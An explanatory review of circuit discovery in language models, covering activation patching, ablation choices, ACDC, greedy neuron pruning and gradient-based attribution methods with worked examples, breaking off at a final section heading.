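# Best-Effort Circuit Discovery in Language Models: Heuristics and Their Limits

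## Circuits, interventions and best-effort search

A circuit is a small part of a neural network that researchers think is responsible for a particular behaviour. Finding circuits is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a trained network does in steps a person can follow. In a language model, a circuit is made up of attention heads, blocks of neurons and the connections between them. Even a small language model contains far too many possible circuits to check them all, so researchers rely on heuristics. A heuristic returns a best-effort circuit, or sketch, which is a candidate that is not guaranteed to be complete, the smallest possible or the only one.

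People want circuits for practical reasons. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) noted that developers keep finding unexpected and sometimes harmful behaviour in models years after training them. They hoped that a detailed account of the computation would explain such problems and perhaps predict new ones. An engineer might also use a circuit to find which part of a model to edit when it makes a systematic error, and an auditor might use one to find inputs that are likely to make the model fail.

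### The transformer as a graph

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vector at each position passes through the model's layers, and each layer adds to it. Elhage and colleagues call this running total the residual stream. The stream does no processing of its own, and it is the only channel between layers.

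Attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks both add to the stream. An attention head moves information between tokens by reading the stream at some positions and adding to it at another. An MLP block works on one position at a time. It contains simple units called neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that this field uses as a standard research subject, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block. After the final layer, the model turns the stream at the last position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

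Because the layers communicate by addition, the model can naturally be described as a graph. If a token vector y₀ passes through two successive components with outputs y₁ and y₂, a third component receives y₀ + y₁ + y₂, where y₁ is still a separate term even though another component sits in between. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) expand the whole model this way in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*. Each component becomes a node, with an edge to every component in a later layer. A researcher can alter the edge from the first component to the third by changing y₁ only in the sum that the third component receives, while every other component still receives the original y₁.

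A head takes three inputs from the stream. Its query and key inputs determine which positions it attends to, and its value input determines what it copies. The usual graph gives each input its own incoming edges. In GPT-2 small, each input of a first-layer head can receive only the token vector, while each input of a twelfth-layer head can receive the token vector and 143 earlier outputs. Summed over all layers, there are 31,320 edges into heads, 1,014 into MLP blocks and 157 into the final output, for a total of 32,491. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) gives the same total.

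### A task and its corrupted twin

The standard example in this literature is indirect object identification, or IOI. The prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right continuation is "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, chose the task partly because a simple procedure solves it: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one left over. Across 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. They traced back from the output and arrived at a circuit of 26 attention heads.

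That circuit had one modest practical use. It suggested that the model relies on detecting the repeated name, so Wang and colleagues built prompts that repeat both names, for instance by inserting the sentence "Mary had a good day". The model ranked John above Mary 23% of the time on these prompts, against 0.7% on ordinary ones. A control sentence that repeated John's name instead had no such effect. Wang and colleagues concede that someone with enough patience could have found these prompts without the circuit.

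To find the components responsible for a behaviour, a researcher pairs the clean prompt with a corrupted one, a near copy in which the behaviour or the answer changes. Changing the second "John" to "Mary", for example, makes "John" the right answer. If it becomes "Sally" instead, as in the experiments of Hanna and colleagues, no name repeats and the model gives John and Mary about equal probability. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, tabulate several such variants and what each one traces. They warn that these experiments can only find components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. A component that just signals that the next word should be a name does the same thing in both runs, so comparing the runs will never reveal it.

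### Patching, noising and denoising

Patching replaces an activation, the value that some part of the model computes during a run, with its value from another run. It takes three runs: one on the clean prompt, one on the corrupted prompt, and one in which the researcher swaps the activation and lets everything downstream recompute. Patching a component changes what every later component receives, while patching an edge changes what only one of them receives.

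The swap can go in either direction. Noising puts corrupted activations into a clean run to see what breaks, while denoising puts clean activations into a corrupted run to see what recovers. Roughly, noising identifies parts that the behaviour needs and denoising identifies parts that are enough to restore it. These two findings are not interchangeable, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with a pair of toy circuits.

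Suppose component C produces the right answer only when A and B both send it the right signal, as in an AND gate. Noising either A or B breaks the behaviour, but denoising only one of them doesn't restore it, because the other still carries its corrupted value. Now suppose either signal is enough, as in an OR gate. Denoising either A or B restores the behaviour, but noising only one of them has no effect, because the other signal is enough. So a researcher who only noises single components will miss both inputs of an OR gate, and one who only denoises single components will miss both inputs of an AND gate. Real transformers contain both arrangements. A head that depends on an earlier head behaves like part of an AND gate, and heads that duplicate each other's work behave like an OR gate.

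Denoising also overstates the importance of components near the output. A late component's clean value already reflects everything computed upstream, so restoring it can recover the answer while revealing little about how the model computed that answer.

### Three kinds of ablation

Ablation removes a part's contribution. In a network built out of sums, there is no neutral way to do this, because some number has to replace that contribution. For example, a head's output along one direction of the residual stream might be 6 on the clean IOI prompt, 5 on average over many similar prompts, and 4 on the corrupted prompt. Zero ablation sets the output to 0, mean ablation sets it to 5, and resample ablation sets it to 4.

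Zero is the crudest of these values. Later components may depend on receiving roughly 5 from this head whatever the prompt, so if they get 0 the behaviour can collapse for reasons unrelated to names. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy and used means instead. They averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, because an average over ordinary IOI prompts would have preserved the information that a name repeats.

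Mean ablation can replace a component's output with a value the component never produces. In *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) give the example of outputs that lie on a circle, whose average is the centre. Resample ablation inserts a value the model does compute on some prompt, and Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) prefer it for that reason in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. However, the result then depends on which prompt supplied the replacement.

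These choices can change what a researcher finds. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) searched for the known IOI heads by patching one head at a time and measuring the probability of the correct name. They used the same model and task with two kinds of corrupted prompt. When they swapped a name, they detected one of the three main heads that copy the answer to the output and neither of the two that detect duplicates. When they added random noise to the name instead, they detected none of the copying heads and one of the duplicate detectors.

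### Logit difference and KL divergence

Each of these experiments needs a measure of how much the output changed. One such measure is the logit difference, which on the IOI prompt is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". This equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. GPT-2 small averages 3.56 on IOI prompts, and at that value "Mary" is about 35 times as likely as "John".

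The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead compares the whole output distributions of the intact and altered models. It is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all possible next tokens, where p is a token's probability in the intact model and q is its probability in the altered one. The sum is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

The example below shows how the measures can disagree. In a demonstration notebook for TransformerLens, a software library for such experiments, GPT-2 small gives "Mary" a probability of 70% on a close variant of the IOI sentence. The other figures are invented, and "everything else" counts as a single outcome.

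| Run | Mary | John | Everything else | Logit difference | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 2.64 | 0 |
| Head A ablated | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| Head B ablated | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.70 | 2.64 | 0.43 |

Removing head A makes the model start to confuse the two names. Removing head B makes it less likely to produce either name but leaves the ratio between them unchanged. Only head A matters when measured by logit difference, while both heads matter under KL divergence, head B more so. Logit difference is more useful for studying how the model chooses between Mary and John, and Heimersheim and Nanda trust it most when measures conflict. It can still mislead, because in a corrupted run that favours John, a patch that just damages the model will lower John's probability and so look like a partial recovery.

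Conmy and colleagues favour KL divergence for automated searches because it applies to any next-token prediction without a specified right and wrong answer, and because a search cannot improve its score by overshooting the full model's performance. They had seen such overshooting in an early version of their method that maximised logit difference, where the score of the shrinking subgraph varied between 1.5 and 5.0 within a single run.

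### What a circuit claims

A circuit is a subgraph of the model's computation, a set of components and edges leading from the input to the logits. We run a circuit on its own by keeping the whole model and ablating every edge outside the circuit. With resample ablation, each component receives the sum of k·z + (1 − k)·z′ over its incoming edges, where z is the sender's output in the current run, z′ is the sender's output on the corrupted prompt, and k is 1 for edges in the circuit and 0 for the rest. The result is the same as running the ordinary model on the clean prompt if every edge is kept, and on the corrupted prompt if none are.

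Circuit searches commonly have one of two targets. Bhaskar and colleagues fix how sparse the circuit must be and seek the subgraph whose output diverges least from the full model's. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) instead defines the target as a minimal subgraph whose loss of performance stays within a fixed tolerance. A best-effort circuit is the output of a heuristic that pursues one of these targets but cannot prove it has reached it. Heimersheim and Nanda note that people in the field typically don't claim to have found the smallest set of components. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues define a circuit as a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the model's performance, and they include in the definition that the subgraph found will vary with the graph, the selection rule and the measure.

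People often conflate the claims that a circuit's parts matter, that they suffice, and that they are the mechanism. The toy gates show how these claims differ. In the AND gate, noising A breaks the behaviour, so A matters, but A alone does not suffice. In the OR gate, noising A changes nothing, so A seems not to matter, yet it suffices when B is gone. A circuit containing only A would therefore pass a sufficiency test for the OR gate and still be wrong about the mechanism, because it omits B, which produces the behaviour when A fails.

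With the heads outside the IOI circuit ablated, the circuit keeps 87% of the full model's logit difference. This is good evidence that its 26 heads nearly suffice among the heads, on prompts of this form, but it doesn't show that they suffice without the MLP blocks, which stayed on. When Wang and colleagues knocked out every MLP block after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task. To support a claim of mechanism, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) asks that patching restore the behaviour, ablation destroy it, a simpler replacement preserve it, and the effect carry over to new examples. Even all four results together may not identify a single subgraph. When Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the same search on a copying task, they got different sets of edges that did the same job.

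### The size of the search

Each of the 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small is either in a circuit or out of it, so there are 2 to the power 32,491 possible subgraphs, a number with 9,781 digits. Many are effectively duplicates because they contain edges that lead nowhere, but discarding them still leaves too many to check. Knowing the circuit's size in advance would also leave too many. Conmy and colleagues' method kept 68 edges for a task in which the model must complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, and there are roughly 10 to the power 210 ways to choose 68 edges from this graph.

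That example uses a small model and a coarse graph. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) gives every component a separate node at each token position. The resulting graph has about 590,000 edges for GPT-2 small on IOI prompts and about 25.7 million for Meta's Llama-3-8B. A finer graph can express a more precise circuit, but each added edge doubles the number of candidate circuits.

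Testing edges one at a time is feasible for a small model, at 32,491 patched runs per prompt, but these tests fail on the AND and OR gates. So every practical method takes shortcuts. Some methods start at the output and discard edges one by one, without revisiting earlier decisions. Others use gradients to estimate the effect of every edge at once, or attach an adjustable switch to each edge and train the switches. All of them examine only a tiny fraction of the possible subgraphs.

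## Greedy search from the output backwards

Researchers first searched for circuits by hand. They looked for the components that act directly on the output, then for the components that act on those, and worked back towards the input. This search is greedy because the researchers settle each step before starting the next and rarely go back. The ACDC algorithm later automated most of it. In the two best-known hand searches, for IOI and for comparing years, the researchers had to make many decisions.

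### Path patching

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching for the IOI task. Ordinary patching of a head changes everything downstream, so a large effect could come from the head acting on the output directly or through other heads. Path patching isolates the direct influence of one head, the sender, on one receiver, which can be the final output or the query, key or value input of a later head.

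1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a second prompt with three unrelated names, and store the activations from both runs.
2. Run the original prompt again, but give the sender its output from the second prompt and hold every other head at its stored original output. Record the value that the receiver takes.
3. Run the original prompt a last time with the receiver set to that recorded value, and let everything after it recompute.

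The change in logit difference, averaged over more than 200 pairs of prompts, measures how much the connection matters. Holding the other heads fixed in step 2 blocks every route that passes through another head. The MLPs still recompute their outputs, so a "direct" effect in this work can pass through them.

### How Wang and colleagues traced the IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues began with the direct path from each of the 144 heads to the logits. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 greatly reduced the logit difference. (The first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero.) These heads put 59% of their attention on "Mary" on average. To check that they copy names in general, the researchers calculated what each head would write if it attended only to a single name. That name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for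 an average head. They called these heads name movers. Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, worked against the right answer.

Wang and colleagues next asked why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John". They traced only the queries, one of a head's three inputs. They left out the values because the name movers seemed to just copy the name they attended to, and the keys because "Mary" comes so early in the sentence that its key probably carries little information about the task. Path patching into the queries identified four heads, which they called S-inhibition heads, where S is the subject, "John". When they patched all four, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

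The S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John". Their output carries both the name to avoid and the position to avoid, but position has the larger effect. Wang and colleagues tested this by replacing the heads' output with output from sentences in which one or both were reversed. Reversing only the position moved the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, which means the model now gave "John" the higher logit. Reversing only the name lowered the difference to 1.77.

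These heads don't attend to the first "John" themselves, so they must get its position from earlier heads. Wang and colleagues traced their value inputs and found two heads that attend from the second "John" back to the first, and two that attend to the word after the first. The second pair are induction heads, a known type of head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and attends to whatever followed it. Induction heads rely on earlier heads that mark each word with the word before it, and tracing their keys led to two of these. Tracing the keys of the S-inhibition heads added three more heads with less clear attention patterns. Wang and colleagues then knocked out the name movers, found that other heads took over, and added eight of them as backups.

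| Class | Heads | Role in the example prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Attend from the second "John" to the word after the first |
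| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Mark the word after the first "John" as following "John" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Mostly take over when the name movers are gone |

The total of 26 heads depends partly on where they stopped searching. They kept backup heads whose effect on the logit difference exceeded 2%, a cutoff they call arbitrary. They skipped some checks on the duplicate token heads for lack of time. They also never traced the MLP blocks, although knocking out the first block alone makes the model prefer "John".

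### The greater-than circuit

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, applied the same approach to prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which GPT-2 small should continue with 33 or more. They scored the model by the total probability it gives to two-digit years above the start year, minus the total for other years. The intact model scores 81.7%. The corrupted prompt changes 32 to 01, so a component that normally favours years above 32 will favour years above 01. Unlike Wang and colleagues, they counted each MLP block as a node, giving 156 candidates.

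MLPs 8 to 11 and head 9.1 had the largest direct effects on the logits. MLP 11 relied mostly on the three MLPs before it. MLP 10 feeds both the logits and MLP 11, and patching both routes at once showed that MLP 10 depended mainly on MLPs 8 and 9. MLP 9 relied on MLP 8 and head 9.1, and MLP 8 relied on six heads in layers 5 to 8. The heads attend to the start year and carry it to the end of the sentence, where MLPs 9, 10 and 11 raise the probability of later years.

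After MLP 9, the next node to trace back from was head 9.1. Hanna and colleagues skipped it because tracing it meant tracing its queries, keys and values separately, and they were mainly interested in the MLPs. In an appendix, they traced the heads' value inputs back to MLPs 0 to 3 and three heads in the first layer. They did not trace the queries there either, although corrupting the queries and keys together reduced the circuit's performance by about 15%.

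To test the circuit, the researchers let the real prompt reach the output only along the circuit's paths and fed the 01 prompt to everything else. The score was 72.7%, compared with 81.7% for the intact model. Swapping the two prompts gave −36.6%. This is strong evidence that they had found the main route for these prompts. The longer circuit from the appendix scored 71.5%, but its heads still received their queries from the intact model, so that score does not test the part the researchers had set aside.

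### ACDC, line by line

Conmy and colleagues automated the tracing with ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). The researcher still chooses the behaviour, the prompts, the measure and the graph, and ACDC then selects which edges to keep. G denotes the full graph, H the current circuit and τ a threshold.

1. Set H to the whole of G.
2. Sort the nodes so that the output comes first and the input last.
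3. Take the next node, v, and go through the components w that send an edge into it.
4. For each w, form H′, which is H without the edge from w to v. That edge now carries its value from the corrupted prompt.
5. If KL(G, H′) − KL(G, H) is less than τ, replace H with H′ for good. Otherwise keep the edge.
6. After the last node, return H.

Here KL(G, H) is the KL divergence between the full model's output and the circuit's, averaged over the prompts. Suppose earlier removals have brought it to 0.120, and removing one more edge would bring it to 0.126. The increase is 0.006, so the search removes the edge if the threshold is 0.01 and keeps it if the threshold is 0.005.

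Working backwards saves effort because the search can drop all of a node's incoming edges once the node has lost all its outgoing edges. Nothing that enters the node can then affect the output.

ACDC tests each edge in the model left by its earlier removals, whereas the hand searches mostly tested each connection in an otherwise intact model. By the time ACDC reaches the first layers of GPT-2 small, thousands of edges in later layers may already carry corrupted values. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) also notes that each decision depends on the removals already accepted.

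In one IOI run, ACDC took eight minutes on a single Nvidia A100 GPU and returned a circuit with nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had found. For the greater-than task, all 68 edges it kept also belong to the hand-made circuit. So ACDC can find real structure quickly, at least when the circuit it returns is small, but runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took hours. ACDC is still a standard method, but *Circuit Condensation* (2026) ran it only on its two smallest graphs, where a run took 3.4 to 5.9 hours.

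### Small losses add up

The threshold limits how much each removal can raise the KL divergence, but it puts no useful limit on the total increase. If 100 removals each raise the divergence by 0.009, they all pass a threshold of 0.01, and the circuit ends up with a divergence of 0.9. That is about twice the 0.43 caused by removing head B in the earlier table. With the same threshold, ACDC would have kept any edge whose removal raised the divergence by 0.011 when tested.

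The final divergence is the sum of the changes at each accepted removal, so it must be below τ times the number of removals. With thousands of removals, this bound is far too loose to be useful.

The losses add up in practice. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on a four-layer attention-only model that fills in variable names in the documentation of Python functions. The graph has 1,377 edges. In the table, the logit difference compares the correct variable name with the wrong ones.

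| Circuit | Edges | KL divergence | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| ACDC on KL, τ = 0.005 | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| ACDC on KL, τ = 0.095 | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |
| ACDC on logit difference, τ = 0.067 | 98 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Earlier hand-made circuit | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |

A reader can't tell how good the circuit is from the threshold alone. With τ at 0.095, the final divergence was about 13 times the threshold, and the circuit no longer favoured the right name. With τ at 0.005, it was 66 times the threshold, though the circuit still did the task. The theoretical ceiling for the run with τ at 0.095 was about 128. The hand-made circuit of similar size did about as badly, so some of the loss may come from keeping so few edges.

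One remedy is to limit the total shortfall. *LAWFUL* (2026) starts from an empty circuit and repeatedly adds whichever component helps most, until the circuit's total shortfall is within a set share of a baseline score. It then prunes the circuit while keeping the shortfall within that limit. This bounds the loss but doesn't guarantee the smallest circuit, because the search never removes components that it kept at an earlier, looser limit.

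### The choices left to the researcher

There is no rule for choosing the threshold. Conmy and colleagues used 0.0575 in their IOI run with nine heads. At 0.00398, ACDC kept 443 edges and included several heads that Wang and colleagues had not listed, such as 9.2 and 11.11. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran ACDC at a range of thresholds on Pythia, a family of open language models. They looked for the best trade-offs between circuit size and KL divergence, and a human reviewer then picked one threshold for each model from a filtered list. One of the chosen circuits kept 32.9% of the model's edges.

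ACDC's results also depend on the measure it uses. On the Python task, it came closer to the known circuit with logit difference, while on IOI and greater-than it did better with KL divergence. Removing a head that lowers the right answer's score raises the logit difference, so the removal counts as an improvement and passes any threshold. ACDC never found the negative name movers in IOI with logit difference, and with KL divergence it found them only at very low thresholds, in circuits that also contained many other heads. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) mentions an optional setting in the ACDC code, called absolute-value thresholding, which judges an edge by the size of the change in either direction. The setting was turned off in that paper's own runs on the Python task.

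The choice of replacement activations had the most erratic effect. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two tiny transformers built with Tracr, a tool that compiles a known program into a transformer's weights. ACDC did poorly when it filled removed edges with activations from other inputs, but with zeros it recovered both circuits perfectly at every threshold above zero. On the Python task, zeros gave much worse results. At a threshold of 0.067, switching to zeros increased the circuit from 98 edges to 177 and its KL divergence from 0.67 to 3.35. A researcher who doesn't already know the circuit has no obvious way to tell which replacement will work better.

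The choice of nodes limits what a search can find. In the Python model, one head does two different jobs at two token positions. The researchers who made the earlier circuit by hand could separate these jobs, but ACDC could not, because its graph used one node for the head at all positions. Conmy and colleagues split nodes by position for prompts such as "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't", which GPT-2 small should complete with "he". The node with the most incoming edges was MLP 7 at the word "is". A graph without positions would have shown that MLP 7 matters, but not at which word.

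The last choice is the order of visits. ACDC normally goes through the heads in a layer from the highest number to the lowest. On a task where a two-layer model must continue a repeated sequence, such as completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley", Conmy and colleagues got better results by going from lowest to highest. Head numbers are arbitrary labels, so this is a reason for caution about reading meaning into individual edges. Order can matter when two parts do the same job, because the search discards the one it visits first and then has to keep the other. *LAWFUL* reduces the problem by pruning in eight random orders and keeping the smallest result.

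Conmy and colleagues describe ACDC as very sensitive to its settings and metric, and they claim only that it automates part of the work of finding circuits. That seems to me a fair description of a tool for generating candidate circuits, and the sensitivity is a reason to distrust any single run.

### Dropping neurons one at a time

Researchers still use greedy steps, but at a much finer scale. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) studies how Pythia-1b makes verbs agree with their subjects. The model should prefer "is" after "The key to the cabinet" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". The paper calls the logit difference between the two verbs the agreement gap. It averages 3.48 in favour of the right verb.

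Earlier tests had shown that attention head 13.7 carries most of the information about grammatical number from the subject to the end of the phrase. To find the neurons that work with it, Yao and colleagues ranked neurons with a gradient-based score and added a few by hand, for a total of 21 candidates. They then pruned the set with leave-one-out tests. In each round, they removed each neuron in turn, re-evaluated the circuit on 400 pairs of sentences, and dropped the neuron whose removal made the least difference. After three rounds, 18 neurons remained, ten at the subject and eight at the position where the model predicts the verb.

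Unlike ACDC, which drops the first edge that passes the threshold, this procedure compares all the remaining parts before dropping one. Its result depends less on an arbitrary order, but each removal is still final. The three rounds took 60 evaluations (21, then 20, then 19). Testing every possible trio would have taken 1,330, which was probably feasible for a set this small. But on the full edge graph of GPT-2 small, even the leave-one-out procedure could need more than 500 million evaluations, so it is practical only after another method has reduced the number of candidates.

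Yao and colleagues tested the final circuit on 192 new pairs. Replacing its activations with their averages removed 78% of the agreement gap, and replacing them with activations from the sentence with the opposite subject moved the model 83% of the way to the opposite verb. The same tests on the head plus every neuron in the relevant layers and positions, about 6,000 times as many neurons, gave 83% and 88%. The head and 18 neurons in the circuit therefore account for nearly all of the effect along this route, but the head alone scores 67% and 68%, so the neurons add only 11 and 15 percentage points.

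The pruning rule also avoided ACDC's trouble with parts that work against the right answer. Yao and colleagues wanted to keep such neurons if their effect was strong, and the final 18 include five of them. Averaging out all five increases the agreement gap by about 25%.

The circuit still worked on 80 sentences from Wikipedia, where the two scores were 73% and 82%. It did badly when an adverb came just before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often", and swapping in the opposite activations then moved the model only 42% of the way. Yao and colleagues say that building the circuit took several judgement calls and that it may not be the smallest or best one. They also consider it incomplete, since a second head and some neurons at the preposition carry number information too.

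Re-testing after every removal is slow but can make a large difference. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compared it with a one-off ranking in small networks, not language models, trained on addition modulo 31. The greedy method removed the neuron whose removal raised the training loss least, then tested all the others again. The one-off method removed neurons in order of the size of their output weights. In a 256-neuron network that relied mostly on a few neurons, the two methods needed 24 and 25 neurons to keep 95% accuracy. Training that evened out the output weights made the greedy circuit 2.4 times larger and the ranked circuit 12 times larger, because weights of nearly equal size were a poor guide to which neurons the network needed.

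## Estimated importance and learned masks

Even one patched run per edge is often too slow. The position-aware graph of Llama-3-8B has 25.7 million edges, so testing each one once on a single prompt would take a month at ten runs a second. Larger models have more edges, and each run takes longer. Researchers therefore either estimate the effect of every patch from a handful of runs or train a set of switches to select the circuit's edges together.

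### A gradient in place of a patch

Let M be the measure, such as the logit difference, and let an activation have the value a on the clean prompt and a′ on the corrupted one. Patching finds the true effect, M(a′) − M(a). If M is close to a straight line between the two values, this effect is roughly the change in the activation times the slope of M at the clean value:

score = (a′ − a) × ∂M/∂a

This is attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023. When the activation is a vector, the slope becomes a gradient, which has one slope for each entry, and the score is the sum of the products. The method is fast because a single backward pass, the calculation developers use to train networks, gives the gradient for every activation in the model.

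Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied attribution patching to edges and called the method edge attribution patching (EAP). The score of an edge from u to v is (z′ − z) · ∇M, where z and z′ are the clean and corrupted outputs of u and ∇M is the gradient of the metric at v's input. Suppose u's output is (2, 1) on the clean prompt and (0, 2) on the corrupted one, and the gradient is (0.5, 0.2). The difference in outputs is (−2, 1), so the score is −2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.2 = −0.8. EAP therefore estimates that corrupting this edge will lower the logit difference by 0.8.

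Every edge out of u uses the same difference, and every edge into v uses the same gradient, so the whole graph needs only two forward passes and one backward pass for each pair of prompts. Syed and colleagues then removed the lowest-scoring edges, and on average this recovered known circuits better than ACDC did.

### When the gradient is flat

The estimate fails when M is far from linear. For example, M = min(1, a) rises with a until a reaches 1 and then stays level. If a is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, patching lowers M from 1 to 0, so the true effect is −1. But the slope at a = 3 is 0, so the score is (0 − 3) × 0 = 0 and the search would discard the edge.

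In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna and colleagues adapted a remedy called integrated gradients, which averages the slope along the path between the two values. In the example, the slope is 1 over the third of the path where a is below 1, and 0 over the rest. The average slope is therefore 1/3, and the score is (1/3) × (−3) = −1, which equals the true effect.

Their method, EAP-IG, blends the two prompts' embeddings (the vectors that represent the input tokens) in several steps, runs the model on each blend and averages the gradients. It can also use KL divergence as its measure, which EAP can't. EAP would take the gradient at the clean run, where the divergence from the clean run is zero. Zero is the lowest possible divergence, so the gradient is zero for every edge. Hanna and colleagues use five steps, which makes EAP-IG about five times slower than EAP.

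Averaging over a few steps gives only an approximate score. In the example, five evenly spaced steps fall at a = 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The slope is 1 only at the first, so the score is (1/5) × (−3) = −0.6. More steps would reduce this error.

Blending the inputs causes a different error, which more steps do not reduce. Blending moves every activation in the model at once, while patching an edge changes one activation and leaves the others at their clean values. Suppose M = min(1, a + b), where a and b are both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Corrupting a alone leaves M at 1, so its true effect is 0. But a + b is below 1 for half of the blended path, so the average slope is 1/2 and the score for a is −1/2. This score is wrong as an estimate of the patch's effect, but it can be useful because it reveals a part that patching would miss when a backup compensates for it.

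This may help explain an odd result from Hanna and colleagues' tests on six tasks in GPT-2 small. EAP-IG's circuits preserved the model's performance at least as well as EAP's on every task, yet its scores were not consistently closer to the true patching effects. The gap between the two methods' errors was small compared with the errors themselves. However, EAP-IG's scores correlated better with the true effects, with correlations above 0.8 on every task, and its ranking of the top 50 or so edges was closer to the true ranking. On IOI, both methods' circuits levelled off at about 60% of the model's logit difference, while circuits built from exact patching soon passed 80%.

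The intermediate steps may matter less than expected. Averaging two gradients, one from the clean prompt and one from the corrupted prompt, did as well as EAP-IG on five of the six tasks. Hanna and colleagues also tried an existing variant that blends each component's own output instead of the inputs. It produced circuits of similar quality, but it requires more computation as the model gets deeper.

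### Repairing the estimate

AtP\* (Kramár et al., 2024) identifies two reasons why attribution patching misses important components, one of which is saturated attention. If a head already puts nearly all its attention on one token, a small change to its query or key has almost no effect, so the gradient is close to zero even when the full patch would redirect the head. Kramár et al. address this by recomputing the attention weights with the corrupted query or key and using the gradient only for the computation after that.

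The other reason is cancellation. A component may help the answer along one route and harm it along another, so its estimated total effect comes out near zero. Kramár and colleagues randomly block some routes during the backward pass so that the two effects don't always cancel. They also suggest patching random groups of low-scoring components to put a statistical limit on how large a missed effect could be.

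*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) derived the size of the error. If δ is the change in the activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives of M, the error is ½ δᵀHδ plus a smaller remainder. The first term measures how much the slope changes in the direction of the patch. Zhang and Wang found that most of this curvature comes from the network downstream rather than from the patched neuron's own activation function. Curvature through the whole network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Corrections based on the local value gave errors above 750%.

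The reliability score is the size of the curvature term divided by the size of the estimate. A score near 0 means the estimate is probably sound, and a score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. Researchers can then correct only the components with doubtful estimates, and each correction takes about three times as much compute as a backward pass. On Llama-3.1-8B, a version of this correction that splits the patch into five steps cut the error by up to 82%. Applying integrated gradients to each component separately would take about 25 GPU-days per task on models of that size. The correction still treats each component alone, because covering interactions would require a calculation for every pair.

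Relevance patching, or RelP, changes the backward pass. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) set out the rules for Llama models in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. An activation function such as SiLU multiplies its input by a factor that depends on that input. RelP treats this factor as a constant, along with the attention weights and the denominators that normalise the residual stream. Where the model multiplies two varying quantities together, RelP halves the gradient.

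The same idea works on the flat example. At a = 3, min(1, a) equals a × 1/3. If we treat the 1/3 as a constant, the slope is 1/3 and a single backward pass gives a score of −1. If the corrupted value is 2, the rule gives the wrong score, because M stays at 1 and the true effect is 0.

| Method | Corrupted a = 0 | Corrupted a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True effect of the patch | −1 | 0 |
| Gradient at the clean value | 0 | 0 |
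| Gradient plus one-step curvature correction | 0 | 0 |
| Exact path average | −1 | 0 |
| Path average with five steps | −0.6 | 0 |
| RelP's constant factor | −1 | −0.33 |

The curvature correction fails in the first column because the measure is completely flat around the clean value. Zhang and Wang's procedure would at least flag the component, since it treats any estimate of exactly zero as unreliable.

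RelP performs well on real models. In *RelP*, Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) compared the method with attribution patching on 100 IOI prompts in eight models with up to 7 billion parameters. RelP's scores were closer to the true patching effects, especially for the residual stream and MLP outputs. On subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues found that RelP with one backward pass beat integrated gradients with ten in almost every setting.

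*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) uses a set of equations instead of gradients to calculate how much each component contributes to later ones. This avoids the problem of zero gradients, and the method can trace attention heads at particular token positions.

### From scores to a graph

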